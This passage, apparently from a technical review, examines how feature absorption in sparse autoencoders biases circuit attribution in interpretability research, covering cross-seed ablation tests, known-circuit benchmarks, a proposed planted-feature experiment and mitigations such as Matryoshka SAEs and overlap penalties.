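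### Ablations that do not carry over to another SAE

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn different latents. If one has separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" while the other absorbs the first-letter feature into its "short" latent, circuits built from their latents will distribute attribution differently even though the model is the same.

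Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tests whether removing a latent has the same effect as removing its counterpart in another SAE. The experiments use the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, not language models. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and paired every one with the latent in each other SAE whose decoder direction matched it best under a one-to-one matching. If $\delta$ is the change in the encoder's output after removing the first latent, and $\delta'$ the change after removing its match, the error is

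$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25.

| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Latents that passed in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, so the successes are not due to chance. However, most ablations failed to carry over in two of the three settings.

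Li made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoders around, so that each latent wrote its direction on the wrong inputs. None of the 640 pairs passed, so matching decoder directions was not enough. Absorption causes a milder mismatch of this kind, because it changes when the parent latent fires but leaves its decoder unchanged.

The pass rates still can't be used as absorption rates. Suppose the first SAE keeps Chanin and colleagues' two features separate, the second absorbs completely, and later layers preserve the size of a change. The two parent latents then differ only on inputs where the child feature is present. If those are 20% of the parent's inputs, then $\epsilon = 0.20$ and the pair passes, although the two SAEs would give completely different circuits for "short". The child latents write $f_2$ in the first SAE and $f_1 + f_2$ in the second, so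 their error is 1 and they fail. But two latents can fail for many other reasons, such as representing unrelated things.

Li also tried replacing a latent with a combination of up to eight latents from the other SAE, which should help if the second SAE had split the first latent into parts. This added at most five passing pairs in any of the three settings. Absorption could explain why the combinations helped so little, because the child latent writes both the parent and child directions together, but they could also fail if the second SAE never learned the latent.

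*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's 2025 finding that language-model SAEs trained from different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. The study of margin graphs similarly found that one SAE's active latents were a poor basis for reconstructing another's graph. Even if two SAEs had "starts with S" latents with identical decoder directions, those latents could fail to activate on different words. If only one of them failed on "short", the two circuits for that word would differ in whether they included the general letter latent.

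## How to test the bias against known circuits

To measure the bias, a researcher needs a model whose circuit is already known. Compilers can write a chosen circuit into a model's weights, training can impose one, and researchers have worked out a few circuits in ordinary models by hand. These three main sources offer different guarantees, and none yet combines a known circuit with a planned hierarchy of features.

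### Where known circuits come from

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Operations on individual tokens become MLP layers, and operations that move information between tokens become attention heads. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, so the circuit is known exactly. Two of the tasks Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC came from this compiler.

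Compiled models are unrealistic, though, because their variables don't overlap. Lindner and colleagues compressed some of them to create overlap. One compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It had switched from encoding each target position in a separate dimension to encoding them all on a single numerical scale, so the source program no longer described it exactly.

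Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead train transformers to implement a given circuit. They copy a component's activation from one input into the run on another, and train the model to give the answer the program would give if the matching variable were swapped. A second loss penalises any change in the answer when they swap the activation of a component outside the circuit. Of the 86 models, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit. The models' weights look much more like those of ordinary trained models.

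The guarantee covers swapping activations between inputs, but zero-ablating components outside the circuit still affected the output. The guarantee also applies only to whole heads and MLP layers, so it does not identify which direction inside a component carries a variable. Each model performs one small task, and Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on these models because the models have too few features for a meaningful result.

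Circuits worked out by hand in natural models are the most realistic but the least certain to be correct. Lindner and colleagues warn that even careful analyses can be incomplete or wrong. There may also be no single correct list of edges, since Bayat Makou and colleagues got different, equally good edges from repeated runs. The small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained as a check are a better precedent. These models used two rules, one that copied a token from the prompt and one that answered from a memorised table. The difference between the rules is similar to that between a general letter feature and a stored spelling. Before any circuit search, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components in six models.

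### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark adds

*MIB* mostly scores circuits by faithfulness, because nobody knows the true circuits of most of its language models. It also includes one model trained in the style of InterpBench on the Mary and John task. That model's true circuit is known, so *MIB* can score its edges by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a true edge above a false one. The table compares these scores with CMD, the distance from perfect faithfulness, on the same task in two natural models.

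| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching had the best faithfulness on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. *MIB* suggests that this may be because exact patching is slow, so it was run on fewer examples, and because it tests edges one at a time. This result comes from only one small model, but it shows why a test of the bias should score circuits against the true edges as well as the model's behaviour.

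The benchmark's other track tests whether a set of latents or directions represents a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in addition. If a researcher copies the carry from "30+47" (which has none) into the run on "17+25", the answer should change from 42 to 32. SAE latents did no better than raw activation dimensions in this track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods improved results substantially in a competition built on the benchmark. However, the variables in this track are hypotheses about how the model works, since nobody built them into it.

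### Hierarchies without circuits

Some compiled programs contain parent and child features by accident. For example, a program that marks vowels would keep both "is a vowel" and "is the letter A" in its residual stream. But neither InterpBench nor the benchmark includes such pairs by design or varies them.

Synthetic data for testing SAEs has planned hierarchies. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a child can occur only with its parent and never with a sibling. Zhang and colleagues' generator is smaller, and all child features in it share a parent direction. Chanin's study of SAE benchmarks uses 92 classification tasks built on known features, some of them combinations such as "capital L or lowercase l".

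All of these can be used to check whether a latent matches a feature. But the activations do not feed into a computation with a known circuit, so there is no correct attribution value to compare against. Adding a small circuit to such a generator would provide that value.

### A proposed experiment

No published study appears to have carried out the design proposed here. It uses one parent feature, "starts with S", with direction $p$, and ten child features, each a word with its own direction $c_i$. The parent is present on 20% of inputs. Each child is present on 1%, only when the parent is present and never with another child, so half of the parent's inputs contain none of the ten children. All eleven directions are orthogonal to one another and to those of the background features, which come from the SynthSAEBench generator.

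1. **Build the upstream part.** Component $L$ writes $p$ whenever the input starts with S, and component $W$ writes $c_i$ for word $i$. Their sum, plus the background features, is the activation $x$.
2. **Build three outputs.** Each has the form $m = a\,(p\cdot x) + b\sum_i (c_i\cdot x)$. One reads only the parent ($a=1$, $b=0$), one only the children ($a=0$, $b=1$), and one both ($a=b=1$).
3. **Make the dictionaries.** Start with hand-set SAEs from Chanin and colleagues' proof, with absorption $\delta$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These all reconstruct the planted features perfectly. Then train SAEs of several designs and sparsity levels, and compare those whose explained variance differs by at most one percentage point, both overall and on the planted features alone.
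4. **Run the same discovery method on every dictionary.** Score nodes and edges with gradients, repeat the node scores with exact ablation, and keep the results for single inputs as well as the averages.
5. **Add a control group.** Plant eleven more features with the same frequencies but no hierarchy. If credit shifts just as much among these, absorption is not the cause.

The control group matters because SAEs usually have fewer latents than the data has features, and a narrow SAE can mix correlated features even when neither implies the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, for example, recommend 4,096 latents for their 16,384 features. Their generator makes a child feature stronger when its parent is stronger, which keeps the ratio between them steady and should favour complete absorption. The experiment should therefore run with and without this setting.

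Training one SAE on this kind of data takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU, so training 100 would take only about 25 to 33 GPU-hours.

All three outputs use the same activations, so each dictionary can be used for all of them. At full absorption, the predicted graph for any input that contains a child is the same whether the output depends only on the parent or only on the child. In both cases, $W$ feeds the child latent, which feeds the output with a weight of 1.

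### Measuring where the parent's credit goes

In a transcoder circuit, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes a latent's direct effect as its activation times the product of its decoder direction and the gradient. This quantity can be split into a part that goes through the parent direction and a remainder. With $f_i$ for the latent's activation, $v_i$ for its decoder direction and $g$ for the gradient of the output with respect to $x$,

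$$f_i\,(v_i\cdot g) = \underbrace{f_i\,(v_i\cdot p)(p\cdot g)}_{\text{parent credit } C_i} + f_i\,\big(v_i-(v_i\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot g$$

The three factors of $C_i$ are how strongly the latent fires, how much of the parent direction it writes, and how much the output depends on that direction.

On "short", the parent latent has activation $1-\delta$ and writes $p$, while the child latent has activation 1 and writes $c+\delta p$. The gradient is $g = a\,p + b\,c$, so $p\cdot g = a$ and

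$$\sum_i C_i = (1-\delta)\,a + \delta\,a = a$$

The sum returns the true parent weight at any level of absorption. For the output that reads both features, with $\delta=0.78$, the credit divides as follows:

| | Parent credit | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Child latent | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The result also holds for larger dictionaries. Adding up $f_i\,(v_i\cdot p)$ over all latents gives the amount of the parent direction in the reconstruction (apart from the decoder's constant bias), so every SAE that reconstructs this direction equally well has the same sum. The sum therefore cannot reveal the bias, but it does show whether two dictionaries are comparable. The bias is the share of the parent credit that goes to latents other than the parent latent $P$:

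$$B = 1 - \frac{C_P}{\sum_i C_i}$$

In the two-latent case, $B=\delta$.

If features overlap, $v_i\cdot p$ also includes contributions from other features. In 768 dimensions with 34 features active, these random overlaps would typically add or subtract about a fifth of the parent's strength on any one input. The planted directions should therefore be orthogonal to the background.

### Scoring nodes and edges

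The experiment also needs precision and recall, because parent credit does not show whether the circuit traces the letter back to $L$. Precision is the share of the discovered circuit's nodes or edges that belong to the true circuit. Recall is the share of the true circuit's nodes or edges that the discovered circuit includes. To score nodes, one must first match latents to features. Matching them by when the latents fire is better than matching them by decoder direction, because a fully absorbing child latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both $p$ and $c$.

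The table gives the scores that the earlier formulas imply on "short", assuming that the method keeps every latent with a nonzero effect and every nonzero edge into it, and that error nodes have no incoming edges.

| Output reads | $\delta$ | Node precision | Node recall | Edge precision | Edge recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
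| Parent only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Child only | any | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Absorption does the most harm when the output depends only on the parent and none when it depends only on the child, so the child-only version is a useful check on the method. On inputs such as "snake", where the parent occurs without a planted child, all scores should be 1 at every level of absorption.

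For the hand-set dictionaries, these results follow from algebra, so running the experiments would mainly test the code. The trained dictionaries could give different results, because their child latents might respond partly to $L$, which would preserve some of the missing edges, or their absorption might be too weak to change which nodes survive pruning. If $B$ stays small in trained SAEs, or most of the true edges survive, then the bias can occur but matters little in practice.

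### Carrying the test to the first-letter task

In a language model, nobody can set $a$ and $b$, but a researcher can test the same split on words like "short". The parent direction $p$ is then the direction of a linear probe for the letter S. For a word latent with activation $f$ and decoder direction $v$, the test has three ablations, each a separate run with the SAE's error held constant:

- remove the whole latent by subtracting $f\,v$ from the model's activation
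- remove only its letter component, $f\,(v\cdot p)\,p$
- remove only the remainder, $f\,\big(v-(v\cdot p)\,p\big)$

Chanin and colleagues already did the first and third ablations for one latent. They found a large drop from ablating the whole latent and no significant drop from ablating the remainder. The missing test is to ablate the letter component alone, whose effect can be inferred from the other two results only if the model is linear. If the latent contains both a letter feature and a stored spelling, and either is enough for the right answer, only removing the whole latent would do damage. Chanin and colleagues' two results fit this case too.

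The random control should subtract a vector as long as the letter component, in a random direction orthogonal to the probe. Projecting a random direction out of the "short" latent would typically remove only about a sixth as much as projecting out the probe direction, so a smaller effect would prove little. Reversing the sign is another useful check. When Zhang and colleagues did this to the parent direction they added to activations, the logit for the parent category fell instead of rising, and random directions had weaker effects.

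The test should compare absorbed words with unabsorbed words of similar frequency, because a word with its own latent is probably common, and the model may be more likely to store the spelling of common words. A better control is to compare circuits for the same word using two SAEs for the same layer, one that absorbs the word's first letter and one that doesn't. The model's mechanism is then identical, so any difference between the circuits comes from the SAEs.

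### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a gradient-based method gives the "short" latent most of the credit for the letter S. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the three exact ablations.

| Explanation | Whole latent | Letter component only | Remainder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent absorbed a letter feature | large drop | about the same drop | almost none |
| A backup latent promotes S through another direction | large drop | almost none | about the same drop |
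| The latent contains two routes, either of which is enough | large drop | almost none | almost none |
| The gradient estimate is wrong | differs from the estimate | no clear prediction | no clear prediction |

The planted experiment gives another way to separate absorption from gradient error. If absorption causes the misplaced credit, the misplacement should grow with $\delta$, and exact ablation should show it too. Gradient error should be absent at every $\delta$ with the linear outputs, but a curved output such as $\tanh$ should produce it even at $\delta=0$, and exact ablation should remove it.

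Gradient error is a particular concern in models trained to implement a circuit. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their trained models, which may be why plain EAP did poorly, while EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC. Gradient error is less likely to explain large mistakes about latents in ordinary models. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested ablations of single latents in four pairs of models and SAEs. Where the ablation had any effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for linear probes.

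Even a clear result for absorption does not rule out a word-specific lookup in the model's first layers. To test for one, a researcher could find the earlier heads or neurons that write the S direction on other words, then replace their activations on "short" and "snake" with those from a word such as "dog". If the S direction weakens as much on "short" as on "snake", the two words share a letter detector, and crediting only the word's identity would be a mistake. If it barely changes on "short", that word probably has its own route, and the word-specific circuit may be correct.

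### The gap between probes and causes

The first-letter test assumes that the probe has found the direction the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality* that this assumption can fail badly for individual latents. They took a probe that predicts whether Gemma 2 9B will answer "True" or "False" and ranked SAE latents by how well their decoder directions matched the probe, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

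They then ablated groups of latents of equal size. Removing latents that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random latents changed about 1%. However, removing the probe-only latents shifted the probe's reading more than removing the shared ones did, so a large change in a probe's reading is not evidence of a change in behaviour.

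Parent credit partly guards against this problem because it includes the gradient. If the output doesn't change along the probe's direction, $p\cdot g$ is zero and so is the credit. Parent credit also includes the latent's activation. This matters for the "short" latent, which has low similarity to the probe but fires strongly. Tiwari and colleagues likewise found that choosing latents by both activation and probe alignment changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for alignment alone.

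A probe that is only partly right is harder to detect. If its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the one the model uses, the letter-component ablation captures only $0.7^2$, or 49%, of the letter's effect. The other 51% ends up in the remainder, so about half of an absorbed latent's letter effect would look like a backup's. A researcher can calibrate for this by first splitting the main letter latent's effect on unabsorbed words. If the probe direction accounts for only half of that effect, the researcher should not expect it to account for more than half of the "short" latent's effect.

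Collecting more prompts may not replace these interventions. The first letter never changes in prompts that all ask about "short", and Guo and colleagues prove that recorded activations and outputs cannot, in general, determine the effect of moving an activation in a direction along which it never varied. But the interventions create an activation for "short" without its S, which the model never produces, so the model's response may not reflect how it normally spells the word.

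### What small models can settle

The parent direction is known in the planted experiment, but the experiment assumes that features are linear directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they form hierarchies. The size of the bias in one synthetic setting is therefore weak evidence of its size in a language model. It would be more informative to vary the number of children, how often they occur and how much they overlap, and see whether the bias persists.

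Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement. If a method credits the wrong features in a simple model where the features are known, we have little reason to trust it on similar features in a larger one. Even a method that passes could fail on a language model, where the features are less regular and several routes may lead to the same answer.

A transformer trained to spell would be a closer match. Gupta and colleagues propose training models to implement circuits at the level of subspaces, with many circuits in each model. For spelling, one subspace could hold the first letter and another the word. During training, replacing the letter subspace of "short" with that of "dog" should change the answer from S to D, while replacing only the word subspace should leave it as S. The model would then have a known general letter feature, and if it were trained on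 enough other tasks, it might have enough features to train an SAE on.

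## Ways to reduce the bias

Researchers can train dictionaries with less feature absorption, or keep the dictionary and change how the circuit method assigns credit. Most published work takes the first approach and evaluates it mostly with absorption scores rather than circuits.

### Nested dictionaries

The best-tested design is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs of increasing size at once. The smallest uses only the first few latents, the next uses those plus some more, and the largest uses the whole dictionary. Each must reconstruct the activation without the later latents, and the loss adds up their errors:

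$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes. Bussmann and colleagues also add a small auxiliary term, and other versions add a sparsity penalty at each size.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent belongs to the small SAE and the "short" latent only to the large one. If the "short" latent absorbs the letter and the general latent goes silent, the small SAE can write nothing on "short", and its error rises. In the set-up of the proof by Chanin and colleagues, with a sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$ at both sizes, the loss on "short" is

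$$\underbrace{1 + \delta^2 + \lambda(1-\delta)}_{\text{small SAE}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda(2-\delta)}_{\text{large SAE}}$$

The minimum is at $\delta = \lambda$, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ absorption stops at 10%. In an ordinary SAE, the same penalty favours complete absorption. At 10%, the general letter-detecting latent still fires on "short", so it keeps its edge in the circuit.

Bussmann and colleagues saw feature absorption in SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its latent for female names still fired on "Lily".

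They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and scored them with SAEBench. They compared these with BatchTopK SAEs, which choose active latents by the same rule but have no nesting. Both types averaged 40 active latents per token.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

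If every counted case were complete absorption, averaging over the words would give the general latent 95% of the credit for the letter with the first SAE and 51% with the second.

The direct drawbacks of nesting are modest. Training with five nested sizes took about 50% longer, and the lower reconstruction quality puts slightly more of the activation into a circuit's error nodes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels, so it doesn't make circuits reproducible. The results are also for SAEs, whereas attribution graphs use transcoders.

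### Feature hedging

Nesting has another drawback, which directly affects attribution. *Feature Hedging* describes an SAE that has too few latents to give two correlated features one each. The SAE mixes some of the second feature into the first feature's latent, because this gives a lower reconstruction error than ignoring the second feature. Hedging is caused by the reconstruction error, whereas absorption is caused by the sparsity penalty. Hedging also affects the encoder and decoder alike, and it gets worse as the SAE gets narrower.

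In the simplest experiment, an SAE had one latent to represent both a parent feature, present on 25% of inputs, and a child feature, present on 5% and only alongside the parent. The trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the child direction as of the parent direction, close to the exact optimum of 0.24 for a single direction on this data.

With that direction, the general latent writes $1.17f_1 + 0.28f_2$ on "short" and $0.95f_1 + 0.22f_2$ on "snake". If the output depends only on whether the word is "short", this latent should get no credit. But it gets 28% of the word's effect on "short", and it gets 0.22 on "snake" even though "short" is absent. Hedging therefore moves credit from the child to the parent, the opposite of absorption. In a narrow SAE, the error node contains the discrepancy, so a reader could at least see that something is missing.

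The small SAEs inside a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so they hedge. If the general latent writes $1.17f_1 + 0.28f_2$ on "short", a "short" latent in the larger SAE has to supply the rest, $-0.17f_1 + 0.72f_2$. Attribution then gives the general latent 117% of the credit for the letter, and the "short" latent appears to suppress the letter. These numbers describe the extreme case, in which the inner SAE trains as if it were alone.

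To find out how much real SAEs hedge, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, minus their movement along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

In one case, a single added latent came to track links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction tracked the "rel" attribute, which web pages use mainly for such links.

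*Feature Hedging* also proposes balancing absorption against hedging by weighting the inner SAEs' losses. Absorption adds a negative amount of the child to the parent latent's encoder, and hedging adds a positive amount, so the right weight might cancel the two. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers weighted each SAE's loss at 0.75 times that of the next larger one. Absorption stayed low, and the SAEs beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents identify a concept. But one weight cannot always balance every parent and child, so some latents may still get too much credit and others too little.

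### Penalising overlap between latents

An absorbing latent and its parent latent write partly the same direction, so another approach is to penalise that overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the squared dot product of every pair of decoder directions to the loss. For Chanin and colleagues' pair, with decoder directions of length 1, this term is

$$\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{1+\delta^2}$$

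It rises from 0 without absorption to 0.5 with complete absorption, so a strong enough penalty favours separate latents.

The penalty might do little about the "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B, though, because that latent's estimated cosine similarity with the main S latent is only 0.07, which gives a penalty of 0.005. A weight large enough to affect this latent would also strongly penalize every pair of latents whose features do overlap in the model.

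OrtSAE, an earlier design, penalises overlap between decoder directions. *C²R* (2026) argues that applying this penalty uniformly can destroy rare features early in training, and instead penalises patterns in the latents' activations. Adding the *C²R* penalty to OrtSAE gave further improvements, which suggests that the two methods address partly different problems.

It matters which directions the penalty compares. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses two levels of latents and penalises overlap between one top-level latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the parent latent's encoder and the child latent's decoder give

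$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_2 + \delta f_1) = \delta - \delta = 0$$

at every level of absorption, and the other pairing is also zero. This penalty can discourage duplicate latents but would not discourage absorption. Any protection in that design would have to come from its other rule, that the top level must reconstruct the activation alone, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

### Whether larger dictionaries help

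Using smaller SAEs may reduce the bias, since Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider ones. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a similar trend at larger sizes. They had a language model write new texts similar to those on which a latent fires, then checked whether the latent fired on the new texts too. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, latents fired on 92–94% of the new texts when the SAE had 65,000 latents, but on 85–87% when it had a million. The rate also fell with size in Matryoshka SAEs.

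Absorption would cause such misses, but so would other defects. The filtering also complicates the comparison, because Tian and colleagues removed 51% of latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger for firing too rarely or needing a long context.

Peng and colleagues predict that the trend eventually reverses. If an SAE has only one latent for a parent feature and its two children, it learns a mixture that fires for all three features. With two latents, it learns one for each child and adds the parent's direction to both, so no single latent fires for all three. With three, it can represent the parent and both children. Larger SAEs should therefore recover lost parent features, as long as they can use enough latents per input.

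The table gives a reported example from SAEs trained on Gemini text embeddings. It shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" fired on words with four longer prefixes.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the mid-sized SAE, a separate latent fired on 87% of the "ab" words, and its decoder direction contained some of the general "a" direction, which is a case of absorption. This absorption was gone in the largest SAE.

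However, the largest SAE could use 128 latents per input, while the two smaller ones could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the dip at intermediate sizes disappeared. Sparsity may therefore matter more than size here, which fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that SAEs with fewer active latents absorb more.

The two theories also make different assumptions about how strong the features are. Chanin and colleagues' proof assumes that the parent and child are equally strong, so complete absorption reconstructs everything perfectly. Peng and colleagues let the child be stronger than the parent. The parent latent would then need a negative activation to cancel the excess letter component in the child latent, but SAE activations cannot be negative. Nobody has measured which assumption fits first-letter features in a language model.

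Even if the prediction holds for language models, it does not guarantee correct credit. Peng and colleagues prove for hierarchies that latents fire on the right inputs, but not that they write the right directions. On "short", for any $c \ge 0$,

$$f_1 + f_2 = (1+c)\,f_1 + (f_2 - c f_1)$$

so the parent latent can fire too strongly while the child latent subtracts the excess. With $c = 0.5$ and the earlier weights $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the parent latent gets a credit of 1.5 and the child latent gets −0.3, although both fire exactly when they should.

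There is some evidence that the decoder directions separate too. Among the latents for prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine similarity between these directions was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the largest SAE.

It is unclear how much of this transfers to circuits. The experiments used embeddings, which summarise a whole text in one vector, and Peng and colleagues leave residual streams to future work. Tian and colleagues' SAEs had about 20 to 200 active latents at every size, so their decline could mean either that larger SAEs get worse or that none had enough active latents. Without an independent estimate of how many features a residual stream contains at once, the theory can explain away almost any decline.

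More active latents also make circuits larger. For a ten-token prompt, going from 32 to 128 active latents per token raises the candidate nodes at each layer from 320 to 1,280.

### Changing how the circuit assigns credit

The other approach keeps the dictionary unchanged. The table shows the results of three such methods for the word "short" at full absorption, again with $a=1$ and $b=0.2$. The letter's true credit is 1.0.

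| Method | Credit for the letter | Edge from the letter detector |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 0 (the "short" latent gets 1.2) | missing |
| Parent and child latents grouped | 1.2, including the word | missing |
| Letter direction as its own node | 1.0 | present |
| Lower node threshold | 0 | missing |

Grouping the "starts with S" latent with all latents that write the S direction gives one node whose credit is $a+b$ at any degree of absorption. However, this node no longer distinguishes the letter from the word. Comparing prompts can recover part of this distinction. If the node scores 1.2 on "short" and 1.0 on "snake", the extra 0.2 may come from the word.

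Someone first has to find the latents that belong together. The second SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on decoder directions could in principle find the parts they share. But the letter makes up only about 1.4% ($0.12^2$) of the squared length of the "short" latent's decoder direction, so a sparse reconstruction could easily leave it out. Projecting each latent onto a letter probe is more direct but requires knowing which feature to look for.

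Automated grouping already works for other purposes. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups latents by how they respond to four or five related prompts. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method placed 458 of 1,182 latents into eight groups. Suppressing one set of groups and amplifying another changed the model's answer from another state's capital to Austin for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 for groups made by hand and none for random latents. In three other subject areas, similar swaps worked between 19% and 78% of the time.

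Reading a graph by hand takes about two hours, whereas Birardi and Paulo's method takes 14 to 24 minutes on one GPU. But it names most groups of latents after the token that activates them, so a letter feature absorbed into a word's latent would stay grouped with that word. Birardi and Paulo did not test how sensitive the groups are to the method's thresholds.

**Scoring a direction or subspace.** A researcher can instead make the letter direction $p$ a separate node and remove it from every latent's decoder direction. The node's activation is $p\cdot x$, so the letter detector has an edge to it, and the "short" latent keeps only the word's credit $b$. This corrects the credit and restores the missing edge, but only for features the researcher already suspects. Any error in the probe also affects the result.

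Distributed alignment search instead learns a feature's direction from the model's behaviour. It rotates the activation space until swapping a few coordinates between two prompts changes the answer as intended. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) treats it as an upper reference for SAEs because it trains on the task itself. That training needs suitable prompt pairs for every new feature, so the method tests hypotheses about circuits rather than discovering them.

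Attributing an effect to a larger subspace requires less precision but is less informative. Zhang and colleagues found equal effects for parent and child directions, and attributed the effect to the word family's whole subspace. Removing the parent direction changed the output only a sixth as much as adding it did, so it is unclear how much the model normally relies on that direction.

Lowering the threshold lets rare absorbing latents into a circuit built from many prompts. In the earlier example with 20 absorbed words, this made the circuit fully faithful but increased its size from one latent to 21, and the word latents still received the attribution for the letter.

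Checking prompts one at a time helps show where this has happened. Running the finished circuit on each word takes little compute and lists the words on which it fails. Explaining the failures takes more time or compute. Reading a graph for each of 25 words would take about 50 hours by hand, or 6 to 10 GPU-hours with Birardi and Paulo's method plus the time to inspect the results.

### Do lower absorption scores give better circuits?

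No published study appears to have compared circuits from dictionaries with high and low absorption against a known circuit. The closest evidence comes from two SAEBench tests that ablate latents. Spurious correlation removal is a scored version of Marks and colleagues' experiment with professors and nurses. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether ablating the latents for one concept damages a probe for that concept more than probes for others. Matryoshka SAEs beat six other designs on both tests.

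Chanin's 2026 audit found that neither test is reliable. When the tests ablated 500 latents, scores on both fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On synthetic data with known features, the first test's scores correlated negatively with the SAE's true quality when the test ablated many latents. The high Matryoshka scores are therefore weak evidence of better causal units. The audit did not cover the absorption metric, so it does not cast doubt on the measured drop from 0.49 to 0.05.

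Hoang and colleagues compared ablations across SAE types more directly, using ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 latents each for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the same latent in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. In all three types, removing a latent rarely pushed the output in a similar direction each time, though one might expect it to if a latent were a fixed unit of meaning.

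They also looked for the smallest set of latents that could change which country the model associates with a city. The search selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE, so the Matryoshka SAE's nesting did not give the smallest set.

Neither result measures the accuracy of a circuit. A latent that helps copy a name should promote a different name in each context, so a varying effect can be correct. Hoang and colleagues also did not measure absorption, and the SAEs differ in other ways.

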